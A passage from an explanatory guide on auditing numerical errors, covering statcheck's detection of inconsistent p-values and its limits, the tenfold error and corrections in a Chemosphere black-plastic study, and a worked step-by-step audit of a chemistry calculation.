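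In the psychology papers that Nuijten and colleagues checked, 9.7% of p-values were inconsistent and 1.4% were grossly inconsistent, so about one mismatch in seven affected significance. Of the articles with readable tests, 12.9% had at least one gross inconsistency.

Statcheck applies the interval test before it flags a result. For example, it accepts a report of t(28) = 2.0 with p < 0.05. A t of exactly 2.0 gives p = 0.055, but because the reported t is rounded, p could be anywhere between 0.0498 and 0.0613. That range includes 0.05, so a reader still can't tell from the printed t whether the result is significant.

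Etemady and Roettger (2025), in *Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*, found similar rates among 82,991 p-values from thirteen journals: 12.6% were inconsistent, and 1.5% changed significance when recomputed. They also read the papers' conclusions, which a program can't do. Of 164 cases that changed significance, the text's conclusion matched the wrong p-value in 132. In 23 it matched the recomputed value, so the printed one was probably a typing error, and nine were unclear. Crossing a threshold is therefore good evidence that a discrepancy matters, but somebody has to read the sentence that uses the number to confirm it.

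The errors also tend to make results look significant. In 68% of the linguistics cases where recomputation changed the significance, the paper had reported a significant result. Nuijten and colleagues saw the same tendency in psychology and suggest, among other explanations, that researchers may not double-check results they expected.

Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, criticizes statcheck because it can't handle p-values that researchers have properly corrected, for example because they ran many tests. Of the 18 results it flagged in one of Schmidt's own papers, four were real mistakes and 14 were false alarms. One false alarm concerned F(3, 21) = 3.37 with p = 0.053. Without the correction p would be 0.038, so statcheck reported that the error might change significance, although the paper had used the stricter method. Statcheck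 also passes papers that wrongly omit the correction.

From a later validation by statcheck's developers, Schmidt calculates that 29 of the program's 48 flags were right and that it missed about 27 other inconsistent results, roughly half of all the actual inconsistencies. Many misses come from formatting. Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker for statistical results*, shows that the program fails to detect a result when a semicolon replaces the comma before the p-value.

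These criticisms weaken the estimates of how common errors are, and they mean that a clean report doesn't prove the numbers are correct. They don't affect the distinction between inconsistencies that change whether a result is statistically significant and those that don't. Schmidt, too, thinks the program is useful for catching typing errors in a manuscript before publication.

### A tenfold error in a paper about black plastic

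In October 2024 the journal *Chemosphere* published a study of flame retardants in black plastic household goods. It estimated that contaminated kitchen utensils could expose a person to 34,700 nanograms of the retardant BDE-209 a day. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reference dose is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight per day. For a 60 kg adult that is 420,000 nanograms a day, but the paper calculated 42,000 and concluded that the exposure "would approach" the reference dose.

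*Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2024), published in December 2024, corrected the multiplication and changed the sentence to say that the exposure was an order of magnitude lower than the reference dose. In July 2025, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) reported in a second corrigendum of the same title that they had also misinterpreted the exposure formula. The corrected estimate is 0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117, or about 7,900 nanograms a day. The comparison thus contained both a slip and a set-up error.

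| Version | Exposure (ng/day) | Reference dose (ng/day) | Exposure as a share of the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 34,700 | 42,000 | 83% |
| After the first correction | 34,700 | 420,000 | 8.3% |
| After the second correction | 7,900 | 420,000 | 1.9% |

Both corrections state that the paper's conclusions stand. Toxic-Free Future (2025), the advocacy group where two of the three researchers work, argues that the study's purpose was to find out whether flame retardants from old electronics end up in household products. The group says the comparison with the reference dose appeared in neither the abstract nor the conclusion.

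Before the first correction appeared, the study's lead author told a newspaper that the error did not affect the results or the recommendations. The statistician Andrew Gelman replied in *How a simple math error sparked a panic about black plastic kitchen utensils* (2024) by imagining the error reversed. If a study had reported an exposure of 8% of the reference dose and the true figure turned out to be 80%, its authors would surely have called the error important, so a tenfold error in the other direction matters too. Gelman allows that the advice to throw away a black spatula might survive, but a policy recommendation also implies a degree of urgency, which depends on the size of the risk.

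Most of the disagreement disappears when each conclusion is judged separately. The finding that these products contain flame retardants never depended on the multiplication, but the statement that the exposure approaches the reference dose did, and the authors withdrew it. The abstract is harder to defend because, according to *A Failed Quest*, a critic's account of trying to get the paper retracted, it gave the 34,700 figure itself, which the second correction cut by more than three quarters. The critic also objects to the new estimate because it leaves out utensils with no detectable BDE-209. Including every tested kitchen utensil, and counting those and the peelers as zero, would lower the average to 3,480. The journal kept the paper with its two corrections.

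The limit in this comparison is also less definite than 0.98 s. In *Black spatulas*, Lumley (2025) traces the reference dose to an experiment in which even the highest dose tested did mice no harm. The EPA divided that dose by 300 to allow for differences between species and people and for long-term exposure. An exposure slightly above the reference dose is therefore not known to be harmful, or clearly less safe than one slightly below it. With such a limit, the auditor should report the ratio of the exposure to the limit and how that ratio changed, as well as which side of the limit the exposure falls on. Lumley adds that micrograms would have made the numbers easier to work with. In those units the calculation is 60 × 7 = 420, which few people would write as 42.

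### A full audit

The following problem extends the rate-constant example. A vessel at exactly 25 °C holds 0.0600 mol of the substance, and each mole that breaks down releases one mole of gas. A collector can take 0.360 litres of gas, measured at 0 °C and standard pressure. Is it large enough for the gas released in 0.400 s? A model-style solution might read:

1. T = 25 + 273.15 = 298.15 K
2. RT = 8.314 × 298.15 = 2,478.8 J/mol
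3. Ea/RT = 75,000 / 2,478.8 = 30.3
4. k = 1.00 × 10¹³ × exp(−30.3) = 0.693 per second
5. Fraction broken down = kt = 0.693 × 0.400 = 0.277
6. Gas released = 0.0600 × 0.277 = 0.0162 mol
7. Volume = 0.0162 × 22.71 = 0.368 litres
8. This exceeds 0.360 litres, so the collector is too small.

It makes sense to run the quickest checks first. The quickest is whether the conclusion follows from the answer's own number, and it does, because 0.368 litres is more than 0.360. Calculating an upper bound takes little longer. If all the substance broke down, it would release 0.0600 × 22.71 = 1.36 litres. A 1.5-litre collector would hold all of that, so no error in the rate could matter and the auditor could stop here, but this collector holds only 0.360 litres, so the audit has to continue.

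The next step is to recompute each line with a calculator. Every line passes the strict test except line 6, which gives 0.0600 × 0.277 as 0.0162 instead of 0.01662. The model seems to have dropped one of the sixes. No rounding of the two inputs can produce 0.0162, so this is a slip. Correcting it raises the volume to 0.377 litres. Checking the units takes another minute, and they cancel properly throughout.

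Replaying the calculation takes a spreadsheet but no further knowledge. Carrying all digits changes the exponent from 30.3 to 30.2547 and k from 0.693 to 0.7254 per second, which raises the volume again, to 0.395 litres. So far, each correction has made the solution's conclusion look safer.

The question doesn't specify a standard pressure, so a molar volume of 22.41 litres per mole (at 101.325 kPa) is as acceptable as 22.71 (at 100 kPa). With 22.41, the gas would occupy 0.390 litres, which is still too much.

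The most expensive check needs somebody who knows the subject or a reliable textbook. The product kt gives the fraction broken down only while that fraction is small, because the substance reacts more slowly as it runs out. The right formula is

fraction = 1 − exp(−kt)

An auditor who doesn't know this could still become suspicious by trying a longer time. After 2 s, line 5 would give 0.693 × 2 = 1.39, which is more than all of the substance. At 0.400 s the correct fraction is 0.252, and the volume is 0.343 litres at 100 kPa or 0.339 litres at 101.325 kPa, so the collector is large enough.

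The recomputed values in the table use full precision and the correct formula. Each effect is the change in volume due to one cause, found by correcting the slip, the rounding and the formula in turn.

| Step | Printed value | Recomputed value | Cause | Effect on the volume | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Temperature | 298.15 K | 298.15 K | None | None | Correct |
| 2. RT | 2,478.8 J/mol | 2,478.96 J/mol | R rounded to 8.314 | Included in step 3 | Harmless |
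| 3. Exponent | 30.3 | 30.2547 | Rounding artefact | 0.018 litres too low | Harmless |
| 4. k | 0.693 per second | 0.7254 per second | Inherited from step 3 | Included in step 3 | Harmless |
| 5. Fraction | 0.277 | 0.252 | Set-up error | 0.052 litres too high | Consequential |
| 6. Gas released | 0.0162 mol | 0.0151 mol | Slip, on top of inherited errors | 0.009 litres too low | Harmless |
| 7. Volume | 0.368 litres | 0.343 or 0.339 litres | Inherited; convention difference in the gas volume | 0.004 litres between conventions | Accept either convention |
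| 8. Conclusion | Too small | Large enough | Inherited from step 5 | Decision reversed | Wrong |

Correcting the formula alone lowers the volume to about 0.32 litres, but it stays above 0.360 litres if any one of the other three discrepancies is corrected instead. An auditor who stopped after the calculator and the spreadsheet would have corrected two real faults and become more confident in the wrong decision when endorsing it.

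The last step is to test the new conclusion at the extremes. The gas volume rises with A, amount and time and falls with activation energy, so only one combination needs checking. With the largest A, amount and time and the smallest activation energy that rounding permits, the volume is 0.351 litres. The collector is large enough at every permitted rounding and under both conventions.

### When to write "undetermined"

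If the collector had held 0.350 litres, the audit would have been inconclusive. The best estimate of 0.343 litres fits, but the largest volume the printed inputs allow, 0.351 litres, does not. More arithmetic can't resolve this, because the inputs are consistent with both answers. The auditor should write "undetermined" and name what would settle the question. Here, an activation energy known to the nearest 0.01 kJ/mol would be enough, since the largest possible volume would then be 0.346 litres.

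The choice of convention can also change the conclusion. With a 0.341-litre collector, the gas fits at one standard pressure but not at the other, so the auditor has to check which pressure applies to the question.

Sometimes the effect on the conclusion is clear but the cause isn't, or the other way round, and "undetermined" then belongs in only one of the two columns. With the misprinted RT, the auditor may never learn how 2,477.6 became 2,467.6, but can still say with certainty that it didn't change the conclusion. In other cases, both are undetermined. Nuijten and colleagues give the example of a paper that prints F(2, 56) = 1.203 with p < 0.001. The two numbers contradict each other, and the p-value looks wrong, but if the F value should have been 12.03, the p-value is right and the result is significant. Nobody can tell which number is wrong without the data, so neither the cause nor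 the effect on the conclusion can be determined.
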